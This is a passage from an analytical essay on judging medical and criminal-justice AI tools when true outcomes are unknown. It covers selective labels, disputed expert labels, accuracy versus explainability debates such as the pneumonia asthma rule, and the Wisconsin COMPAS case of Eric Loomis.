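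Medicine has selective labels too. A biopsy can establish whether a lump is cancer, but doctors biopsy only the lumps that worry them. If the software and the doctor both clear a patient who then never returns, she may be well, or she may have become ill and gone to another hospital.

### Rearrest, crime and the other aims of a judge

Even for the 60 people released, court and police data record arrests and convictions, and many crimes lead to neither. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that people who behave the same way may face different chances of arrest depending on where they live. In two hypothetical neighbourhoods, 30 of every 100 released defendants commit a new crime, but police arrest 20 of the 30 in one and 10 of the 30 in the other. A tool that learns from arrests, and has any information related to address, will treat defendants from the first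 neighbourhood as twice as dangerous, and its predictions will look accurate when tested against arrests.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that predict missed hearings, because missed hearings depend less on how heavily the police patrol an area. But a tool that predicts missed hearings well may still predict crime badly, and many people care more about crime.

Judges also have aims that no single outcome measures. A judge might release a man with a 40% risk of missing court because he looks after his disabled mother, and jail another with a 20% risk of reoffending because his next crime would probably be violent. A researcher who counts missed court dates and new crimes equally will conclude that she ranked the two men wrongly, though she may have ranked them as she intended. Economists call this the omitted-payoff problem, because comparing judges with an algorithm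 on one outcome leaves out the judges' other aims. The problem is worse in sentencing, where a judge who gives a first-time fraudster four years may not expect him to reoffend at all.

However, the same point can be used to excuse too much. If every departure from the algorithm might reflect a hidden aim, no evidence could show that a judge had made a mistake. Some hidden aims, such as keeping Black defendants in jail longer, would also be wrong for any court to pursue.

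### Labels that are opinions

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a major US hospital for 11 months while they evaluated five AI tools. The developers' figures looked excellent, including an AUC of 0.93 for a mammogram tool, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists had achieved. But none of the five met expectations in the hospital's own pilot studies, where one tool marked part of the scalp as brain tumour.

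When the managers looked for an explanation, they began to question the labels. The experts who labelled the mammograms had seen only the current image, although a radiologist who ignored a patient's earlier images in practice would be committing malpractice. The hospital's own labels also had problems, and one manager said of the hospital's standard that nobody knew whether the radiologist was right. To estimate a child's bone age, for example, radiologists compare an X-ray of the hand with pictures in an atlas, but they use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day.

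So the pilots showed only that the tools often disagreed with this hospital's radiologists, not that the tools were bad. The hospital went on exploring three of the five anyway. It kept exploring the brain tumour tool because the managers thought their existing way of measuring tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve on it.

Specialists can disagree without anyone being careless. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes two blood specialists who differ over whether a cell in a bone marrow sample is a plasma cell. Each applies a slightly different version of a standard that the profession has never fully written down. A model that learns from one specialist learns that person's version, and a majority vote hides the disagreement. Some labels do not come from specialists at all. *Zones of (un)certainty* describes three doctoral researchers who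 labelled scans of heart arteries themselves because too few experts could read them.

A model that scores 94% against such labels may not be right 94% of the time. Take 100 yes-or-no cases in which an expert panel is right 90 times, and an AI that agrees with the panel in 94 cases:

| AI | Score against the panel | Cases the AI gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees six times, always when the panel is right | 94% | 84 |
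| Disagrees six times, always when the panel is wrong | 94% | 96 |
| Copies the panel, mistakes included | 100% | 90 |
| Makes no mistakes | 90% | 100 |

If AI is scored against expert opinion, a perfect AI can score lower than one that repeats the experts' mistakes. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, object to using expert opinion as ground truth partly because this makes it hard for an AI to outperform every expert, and hard even to recognise one that does.

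Disputed labels can also make a weak model look as good as a doctor. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, model a doctor's answers as flips of a biased coin. If 60% of doctors would choose the majority's answer on a set of cases, another doctor from the same group should match it about 60% of the time. The chance that this doctor matches at least 80 of 100 labels is about 1 in 60,000, but it rises to 99% if 90% of doctors would choose the majority's answer. A low score may therefore reflect the cases rather than the doctor. Someone who guesses would score 50% on both sets, which is only 10 points below the doctor's expected score on the disputed one.

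This model was compared with real readings of 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists labelled each image for nine findings, and the majority decided the label. Three other radiologists then read the same images and matched the label about 95% of the time when the five had agreed, but only 63% of the time when the vote had split three to two.

The AI models in the study did worst relative to the radiologists on the images with the clearest answers. For the task of spotting medical devices, such as tubes, Elangovan and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real findings a reader catches with the share of the reader's flags that are correct. On images with unanimous labels, the radiologists scored 0.98 and two of the leading models scored more than 0.22 lower. On images with split votes, the radiologists fell to 0.72, while the models stayed at about 0.76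 and appeared to be slightly better than the radiologists. A hospital that saw only the average across all images could miss the large gap on the clear ones.

These problems also arise outside imaging. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists read the same transcripts with the same guidelines but reached only slight to fair agreement about which flags were meaningful, so the AI's accuracy depended on whose judgement counted as correct.

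### Questions with no fact behind them

A developer could test whether a sentencing tool reproduces past sentences, but this would measure how well the tool imitates judges, who differ from each other. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even though courts had assigned the cases at random. A sentencing tool that learned the average would reproduce a compromise between judges who disagree about what is just.

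Values also enter decisions that look like pure prediction. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives 100 defendants a 20% risk each, jailing them all stops about 20 from reoffending and locks up about 80 who would not have reoffended. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would not have reoffended, compared with releasing someone who goes on to harm a victim. Testing the tool's accuracy can't settle that comparison, so stricter and more lenient judges may agree about every defendant's risk and still make different decisions.

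*Judging facts, judging norms* contrasts systems that predict facts with systems that predict how people would judge those facts. Courts use the first kind to predict reoffending and help make normative decisions about bail and sentences. This use breaks one of Jacovi and colleagues' conditions for trusting an evaluation, that the measure must fit the contract. Even if a tool passes every test of the contract "predicts rearrest", those results are not evidence that it meets the contract "recommends a just sentence".

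### The case for judging the reasons

People already deal with this difficulty when they review human decisions. An appeal court has no list of correct sentences, so it reads the judge's reasons and asks whether they are lawful and sensible. A doctor who doubts a colleague's diagnosis asks what the colleague saw.

The argument for treating AI the same way starts from the premise that a user needs some evidence before she trusts a system. Without ground truth, test results are weak evidence or none. A system that reasons well is more likely to decide well, so its reasoning is also evidence, and may be the best available. But reasoning is evidence only for someone who can see and judge it. On this argument, both conditions for intrinsic trust are therefore required wherever extrinsic trust is unavailable. The explanation must be faithful, and the model's reasons must fit its user's standards,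 which is known as alignment with users.

The managers in Lebovitz and colleagues' study reached a similar approach without any theory. Once they doubted the labels, they began to compare how the tools worked with how radiologists work, and noticed that a breast ultrasound tool based its output on two cropped images and ignored clinical information they considered very important. They could not have learned this from the published accuracy of 0.88. Experienced doctors could tell from the omission which patients to worry about, though it does not prove that the tool was wrong.

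People can also use reasons to rule out an answer when nobody knows the best one. In the simulation by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive care physicians chose fluid doses for sepsis that differed from their group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour, so they did not agree on a dose. All of them would presumably still reject a dose that the software had calculated from another patient's weight.

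The argument is most convincing on questions of value. Suppose the law forbids giving defendants longer sentences because they are poor. A system that adds six months for poverty has acted wrongly whatever the defendant does later, and its reasoning shows this directly. Testers could also find the problem by changing the defendant's income and checking whether the recommended sentence changes, but only if they thought to test income. The system's reasons must be judged against the law, however, because a judge's approval does not make a reason lawful.

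When a diagnosis is disputed or an outcome is never observed, good reasoning matters only as a sign that the answer is likely to be right, and how reliable that sign is depends on the user.

### When sound reasons accompany wrong answers

A doctor's approval of an AI's reasons is useful only if she approves them more often when the answer is right. Say an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and she finds its reasons sound in 72 of those 80. What her approval is worth depends on the other 20:

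| Wrong answers whose reasons she finds sound | All answers whose reasons she finds sound | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 76 | 95% |
| 16 of 20 | 88 | 82% |
| 18 of 20 | 90 | 80% |

In the last row, she could have skipped the explanations, since 80% of all the answers are right anyway. But she cannot tell which row describes her unless she knows which answers are wrong, and she consulted the explanations because she did not know that. She can test herself on similar cases with known answers, such as tumours confirmed by biopsy, and hope that the result also holds for the uncertain ones.

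A developer who selects explanations by how much doctors like them will also select plausible explanations for wrong answers. Doctors and models may also share mistakes. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, notes that a model can appear accurate because it reproduces historical clinical bias. If doctors have long underdiagnosed a disease in women, a model trained on their records will probably underdiagnose it too. Its reasons will look familiar to those doctors, so their agreement with the model is hardly independent evidence that it is right.

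Users may also have bad standards, or standards they are unaware of. Judges say they consider many factors when setting bail, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a simple rule with two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. In another study, judges who did worse than an algorithm were especially likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. An explanation that mentioned the address would probably reassure such a judge.

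In medicine the opposite error, rejecting a valid new pattern because it looks unreasonable, may matter more. Kaul and Khurshid hope AI will eventually help write clinical guidelines, not just read them. A system restricted to reasons that doctors already accept could never do this. Jacovi and colleagues describe how correlations inside a medical model could lead to research on causes, so an unfamiliar reason can at least give researchers something to test. But a doctor has to treat her patient before anyone finishes that research. She will probably ignore the strange advice, which is sensible in general but will sometimes be a mistake.

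### Expert panels and later outcomes

Since approval of an AI's reasons is uncertain evidence, it is worth recovering as much of the ground truth as possible. In medicine, the easiest way is to ask several experts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends having several clinicians independently apply the same criteria to the same cases, so that evaluators can tell whether an AI disagrees with doctors more than they disagree with one another. If the question has a definite answer, the doctors can settle it together. If they disagree for defensible reasons, for example about whether a medical note is complete enough, the evaluators should keep the disagreement as information.

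*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that experts often differed from one another more than the AI models differed from the expert consensus, and proposes comparing a model with the whole range of expert opinion. This stops one eccentric expert from deciding the result, but it also lets a model pass if it makes the mistakes that experts commonly make. Elangovan and colleagues propose reporting results separately for cases with high and low agreement, which would have exposed the models' weakness on medical devices.

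Later outcomes can reveal experts' mistakes. Biopsies and long-term records are the best available standard for breast cancer, but they take time. A manager observed by Lebovitz and colleagues said that finding a missed cancer takes at least a year, but the hospital's pilots of the two breast tools used at most three months of follow-up and in most cases relied on one radiologist's opinion. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test models on the outcomes of real treatments, taken from medical databases and randomized trials. Outside randomized trials, this runs into the problem of selective labels again, because a database shows only how patients fared on the treatment their doctors chose.

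### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

For bail, randomly assigning cases to judges can narrow the range of possible reoffending rates. In the earlier example, judges released 60 of 100 defendants, 12 of whom reoffended. Suppose more lenient judges in the same court release 80 of 100, and 20 reoffend. If the court assigns cases at random, the two groups of defendants are alike on average. The reoffending rate if everyone were released must then lie between 20% and 40%, because only 20 outcomes are still missing. The earlier range was 12% to 52%.

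The lenient judges' records also allow a fairer comparison of the algorithm with the strict judges. The algorithm can pick 20 of the lenient judges' 80 released defendants to jail, to match the strict judges' release rate, and the records show how many of the remaining 60 reoffended. If 9 did, the algorithm did better than the strict judges, who released 12 people who reoffended. The result would not be due to the algorithm alone, though, because the lenient judges had already jailed 20 people.

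Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences in leniency in this way to compare judges with a machine learning algorithm, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the results. In simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. A model that only imitated the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, probably because it left out some of their inconsistency.

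The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and by being too harsh on low-risk people whose current charge was serious. This is a problem for the view that an AI should reason as its user does. A judge might well object on reading that the COMPAS violence score ignores the current offence, but a developer who gave the charge as much weight as she does could make the predictions worse.

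The gains depend on several assumptions. "Crime" mainly means failure to appear in court. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to guess how those defendants would have behaved if released, and they tried several possibilities. They reduced the omitted-payoff problem by choosing a court where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, and they checked that the gains survived if judges also cared about defendants' jobs and marriages. The simulation let the algorithm decide, whereas a real judge can ignore it. The algorithm was also a purpose-built combination of many decision trees, so its success does not transfer to a points table such as the Public Safety Assessment.

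Rambachan (2024), also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, analysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges want. Even so, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, so hidden aims cannot fully explain their decisions. Letting the algorithm make only the decisions where these mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving them to the judges. Whether it would be better to let the algorithm make all the decisions depended on how one weighed the harm of jail against the harm of misconduct.

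Researchers can also randomize the advice, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in Dane County. Suppose judges without advice release 60 of 100 defendants and 12 reoffend, while judges with advice release 60 of a similar 100 and 9 reoffend. The two groups contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released, so the judges with advice must have jailed three more of them and three fewer people who would not have reoffended. The advice has therefore prevented six mistakes per 100 cases, even though nobody knows how many mistakes either set of judges made. This calculation requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision. It also requires an outcome that counts as a mistake, and no such outcome exists for the length of a sentence.

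## Whether proven accuracy can replace an explanation

Suppose reliable outcome data show that a system diagnoses a disease more accurately than the doctors it advises, but nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. Some philosophers and computer scientists think the doctors should use it anyway, because refusing would mean more wrong diagnoses. Others think that patients and defendants need more than proven accuracy.

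### The case for relying on tests

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments without being able to explain how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to prescribe both drugs because patients got better.

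A plausible explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer, and died more often, than those who did not. London contrasts medicine with engineering, where people understand the forces on a bridge well enough to explain why it will stand. Medical theory is much less complete, so London trusts careful testing more.

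Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, disagrees with London but fairly presents the moral reasoning for his view. Doctors have a duty to prevent harm, and a less accurate system misses more disease and sends more people for unnecessary tests. If an opaque system is right in 95 of 100 cases and an interpretable one in 90, insisting on the interpretable one means five more patients get a wrong diagnosis. London would still restrict each system to the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular diseases. He also wants trials comparing the system with usual care, and regular checks afterwards.

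*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) offers a theory of knowledge to support this position. Under the theory, called computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The paper's example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

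Evidence of reliability can come from comparing the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, checking that its results do not depend on a quirk of the model, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert judgement. A high test score alone does not meet this standard. Buijsman gives the example of software that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a test set, but it would still fail because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

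Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only shift the question of trust from the model to the explanation. A doctor who relies on a heat map needs reason to believe that it shows what the classifier did. If the software that draws the map is as opaque as the classifier, she is no better off. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to the points table of the Public Safety Assessment, which is the model itself. As Ferrario and Loi point out, Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency, writing both that it is not always necessary and that it is necessary but not sufficient.

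Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a more practical argument, that validation protects patients better than the explanations now available. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the three accept explanations of how a model behaves in general but not of its output for one patient. A doctor often has only intuition to judge whether an explanation of a single output is sensible. Ghassemi had already warned in a 2020 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, that explanations could make doctors trust wrong advice too much. She would rather have auditors use explanations to look for bias, and have doctors learn when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because it was trained on a different population.

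### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. But the researchers decided the neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

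They did so because of a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Software that used the rule to choose who could stay at home would have picked people who badly needed a hospital.

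An ordinary accuracy test would not expose the danger, because the patients in the test data had been to intensive care as well. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma:

| | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 50 |
| Test data, in which they received intensive care | 50 |
| If the hospital follows the model and treats them at home | 200 |

The prediction matches the test data perfectly, and removing the rule would lower the test score. But the test measures how well the model predicts deaths among patients who receive the usual care, and the hospital needs it to predict deaths among patients who stay at home.

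The researchers could have corrected the neural network's treatment of asthma, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients. They rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, and the network would have sent them home too. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. In *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Adams (2023) argues that a doctor who used such a model, knowing it might contain more hidden flaws, would be acting irresponsibly whether or not those flaws came to light.

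The researchers' suspicion was probably right. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It has this form:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age and cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that shows how one of 46 factors changes the score, and each g does the same for a pair of factors. A doctor can look at the curves one at a time, and a developer can redraw any that look dangerous. The model had learned the asthma rule, and it also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the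 time because the rule-based system had no rules about those conditions.

The readable model was also no less accurate, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a method that combines many decision trees. Rudin's case for interpretable models relies on results like this, though they come from tables of patient data, not images.

London replies, with good reason, that the neural network was right about what its data could show, which was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die when given usual care. Using it for a different decision would have been a mistake, and London's rule against using systems on untested tasks would forbid that. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, partly agrees, describing the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose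 treatments.

But testing the exact decision means sending some patients home on the model's advice and counting the deaths. Even then, the average result could hide the problem. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients in a trial have asthma, and the advice raises their death rate from 5% to 20%, causing 75 extra deaths. If the advice also saves 100 of the other patients, total deaths fall by 25 and the trial looks like a success. To find the harm, the researchers would have to analyze asthma patients separately, and they might not think to do so unless someone had seen the model's rule about asthma.

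Cinà and colleagues therefore argue that developers don't have to choose between testing and explanation. Developers should test every system thoroughly, and they can also use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial puts patients at risk. I find this hard to dispute, but the asthma example supports less than people often claim. Researchers found the rule while inspecting models before any doctor used them, which is close to the use that Ghassemi recommends. The example provides little evidence about whether a doctor benefits from an explanation with each patient's score.

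### How often anyone proves accuracy

The reliability argument applies only to systems that have been properly tested, and most have not. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in leading medical informatics journals test the model on data from outside the original source. Even good results at one hospital may not hold at another. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. A 2023 letter in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argues that hospitals should repeat the tests on their own patients at regular intervals.

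This weakens the comparison with aspirin, which is the same drug in every hospital and is unaffected by a new scanner. Cinà and colleagues think a radiography machine is a better comparison, because only specialists may operate one, and they must know enough about how it works to avoid its known failures. They add that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and soon go out of date.

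However, an explanation cannot replace the missing tests, because a model can rely on sensible factors and still be inaccurate. The 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats accurate prediction, faithful explanation, user understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties that each need their own evidence.

### Knowing when to depart from advice

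Buijsman's main objection is that, even if outcomes are what matter, an AI's accuracy does not determine them when a person makes the final decision, because people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In one experiment he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from an AI that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

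To use advice well, a person must be able to recognise when to reject it. Suppose a judge learns that a defendant has just found a steady job. The Public Safety Assessment does not include employment, so she can reasonably treat the job as new information. But the COMPAS violence score includes vocational problems, so if she lowers her estimate because of the job, she may count the same fact twice. She needs to know which factors the tool uses to decide whether to adjust for the job.

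How much the judge needs to know is less clear. Krishnan (2020), who defends opaque systems and whose argument Buijsman reviews, thinks a list of the factors the system considered is enough. Such a list would show the judge whether the software had already counted the job, but not how heavily. Cinà and colleagues describe a case where more detail would help. A doctor sees that the AI treated a patient's laboratory result as harmless. She finds the result worrying, so she decides not to trust the prediction. She can make this judgment because a laboratory result has a clear meaning, unlike a highlighted patch of an X-ray.

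Buijsman concedes that the usual explanations have improved people's decisions little or not at all. He thinks this is because they do not produce understanding, since people who see them are no better at predicting what the system will do next. Explanations that do produce understanding might therefore help, but few exist yet. A defender of reliability can also respond by testing the doctor and the AI together. Buijsman accepts that the objection from outcomes no longer applies to an opaque system if it leads to better final decisions despite everything that can go wrong between advice and decision.

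### What the affected person can demand

A defendant could have reason to want an explanation even if the court's software were almost always right. Buijsman compares the reliability argument to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, in which a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough. A criminal trial is the standard example. But if software could predict verdicts with 99% accuracy, most people would still object to cancelling the trials. Meyerson and Mackenzie (2018), whom Buijsman quotes, hold that defendants must have the chance to be heard even when the court doesn't need to hear them to reach the right result.

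Part of being heard is being able to contest a decision. A defendant who wants to check his record for someone else's conviction needs only the list of facts the software used, but to argue that it gave one missed hearing too much weight, he needs to know how much weight it gave. Buijsman thinks there is no good alternative to an explanation for complaints about weight, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the reasoning.

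Several philosophers in Buijsman's review argue that people are owed explanations because they need them to run their own lives. Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people need to understand the rules that govern them so they can plan ahead and hold someone accountable for mistakes. A defendant who knows that missed hearings raise his score has another reason to attend the next one. Vaassen (2022) makes a similar argument from autonomy, and Chan (2023) argues that respect for patients requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation. Lazar (2024) argues that anyone who uses AI to exercise power over other people needs legitimate authority to do so, which good results do not provide.

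Not all of these arguments require an explanation of how a model works. An agency can publish what its software is for, how developers turned that purpose into something measurable, and how well it performs. The public can then object to the system as a whole, though a defendant still cannot challenge his own score. Krishnan adds that auditors can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups, without understanding the model. They may do this better than any individual could, since an explanation of one person's result does not show how the system treats everyone else.

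Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about patients. Suppose software ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive, but a patient would prefer a shorter life with less suffering. The software has ranked her options by someone else's values. She needs to know what the ranking measures and what the other treatments would be like, and an account of the network's calculations would not help her. A reliable prediction also does not settle what to do. If software predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief in the prediction is not enough to justify acting on it.

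People often object that it is unfair to demand more explanation from software than from doctors and judges, who cannot fully explain their own decisions. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, replies that people who make this argument still ask others to explain themselves. Human explanations can be incomplete or dishonest, but they draw on a broad knowledge of how the world works. Adams adds that the social setting of human decisions helps explain them, and that others can examine this setting. A judge's stated reasons may not be her real ones, but a defendant can question them, and an appeal court can overturn a sentence that the stated reasons do not support.

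### Accuracy in diagnosis and in sentencing

The price of insisting on explanations depends on how much accuracy is at stake, and here medicine and sentencing differ greatly. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) describes a study that *Science* published in October 2026. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The percentages show how often each reached the right diagnosis:

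| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians had reference materials for the hard cases. Real patients may be harder to diagnose than simulated ones, and specialists might have done better than generalists. But if even half of the gap held in hospitals, rejecting the system because it lacks an explanation would mean more than 20 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 hard cases. An explanation would have to be very valuable to justify that loss.

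Sentencing instruments offer much less proven accuracy. Larger studies report AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. These figures are not directly comparable with MAI-DxO's because AUC does not measure the share of decisions a tool gets right.

A worked example gives a better sense of them. Take 200 offenders, 60 of whom will reoffend. Assume that the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow bell curves of equal width, and that the court puts its cut-off halfway between the two averages:

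| AUC | Reoffenders flagged | Non-reoffenders flagged | Share of flagged people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 33 of 60 | 63 of 140 | 34% |
| 0.75 | 41 of 60 | 44 of 140 | 48% |

If the court flagged people at random, 30% of those flagged would reoffend. The weaker tool barely improves on that, and even with the stronger one, most of the people flagged would not reoffend. Durán and Jongsma call COMPAS "highly accurate" in a footnote, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

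The reliability argument is therefore strongest for diagnoses that a later test can confirm, when a system clearly outperforms doctors and has been tested on the decision it will inform. It is weakest in sentencing, because the tools are only moderately accurate and a sentence has purposes that no prediction covers. Simple models also seem to predict about as well as complicated ones, so courts would lose little by requiring tools that defendants can check.

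### Explaining the model or justifying the decision

Both sides often use "explanation" for two different things. Suppose an AI model estimates that a former smoker has a 62% chance of lung cancer, and her doctor orders a CT scan. An explanation of the model describes how it arrived at 62%. A justification of the decision gives reasons for the scan, such as that the model's estimates have been accurate for patients like her and that a scan is much less harmful than a missed tumour. The doctor can give this justification without understanding the model, and even a perfect understanding of the model might not provide a good reason for the scan.

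Post-hoc explanations can blur this difference. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. Babic and colleagues warn in a 2021 article, covered in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, that such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the model works. A heat map that draws a doctor's attention to a visible tumour helps her justify a scan, because she can point to the tumour. If she sees nothing in the highlighted area, the map gives her no further reason to believe the model's score.

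Buijsman concludes that people mainly need to be able to explain the decision, which they can sometimes do with an opaque model if it has the right role. He describes a sepsis system that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on test results that she understands. He also describes an insurer whose software can approve claims but not reject them. An employee examines the remaining claims without AI and can explain any rejection.

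A court could try the same approach at bail hearings by letting software recommend release but never detention. The judge would have to find her own reasons for jailing anyone. But she would know that the software had not recommended release for any defendant who reached her, and this could influence her without appearing in her reasons. The arrangement would also do nothing about high-risk defendants whom judges release because their current charge is minor, a common mistake in the bail data that Kleinberg and colleagues studied.

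So a patient is usually owed a justification. She can ask what the evidence for the diagnosis is, what the alternatives are and how well the software works for people like her, and she can refuse treatment. If a biopsy confirms the cancer, it hardly matters how the software came to suspect it. She has a stronger claim to an explanation of the model when nothing else supports the recommendation, as with a dose from dose-AI, but even then a good test record may help her more than an explanation.

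A defendant cannot refuse a sentence, and no later test will confirm that it was right. The court owes him its reasons, and if they include a risk score, he cannot respond to them without knowing how it was calculated. A judge who adds a year to a sentence because of a COMPAS score of 8 should be able to show the defendant which facts produced the 8 and how much each one counted.

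## What courts and regulators require

In the best-known case about sentencing software, Wisconsin's highest court decided in 2016 that defendants have no right to learn how much each fact counted towards their COMPAS scores. US medical regulators and the European Union ask for more explanation, though not always for the person affected. The existence of these rules is not evidence that the explanations improve anyone's decisions.

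### The case of Eric Loomis

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Supreme Court of Wisconsin case, concerned a man whom prosecutors believed to be the driver in a drive-by shooting and charged with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the other three charges when choosing a sentence.

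The report prepared for the judge included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

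Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He gave three reasons. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information. The score described groups of people rather than him as an individual. And the software took his sex into account. His expert witness added that a judge reading the scores does not know whether COMPAS has compared the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

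The court rejected all three arguments. In the earlier cases that Loomis cited, defendants had been unable to see information that the judge used. Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, one of which listed 12 past arrests. He could correct any wrong answers and argue that other evidence showed the scores were inaccurate. The court accepted that he could not examine how the software turned the answers into scores, but it did not think due process required that he be able to.

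The justices agreed that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department had explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offence. But the court thought that a judge who weighs the score alongside other facts is still sentencing the defendant as an individual.

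On the third argument, the two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treats being male as a risk factor or only compares men with other men. Nobody could settle the question because the formula was secret. The court still concluded that using sex made the predictions more accurate and was therefore acceptable, although no judge in the case had seen how the calculation worked.

Wisconsin judges may use a COMPAS score to divert low-risk offenders from prison and to set the conditions of probation. They may also consider it when judging whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the determining factor. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

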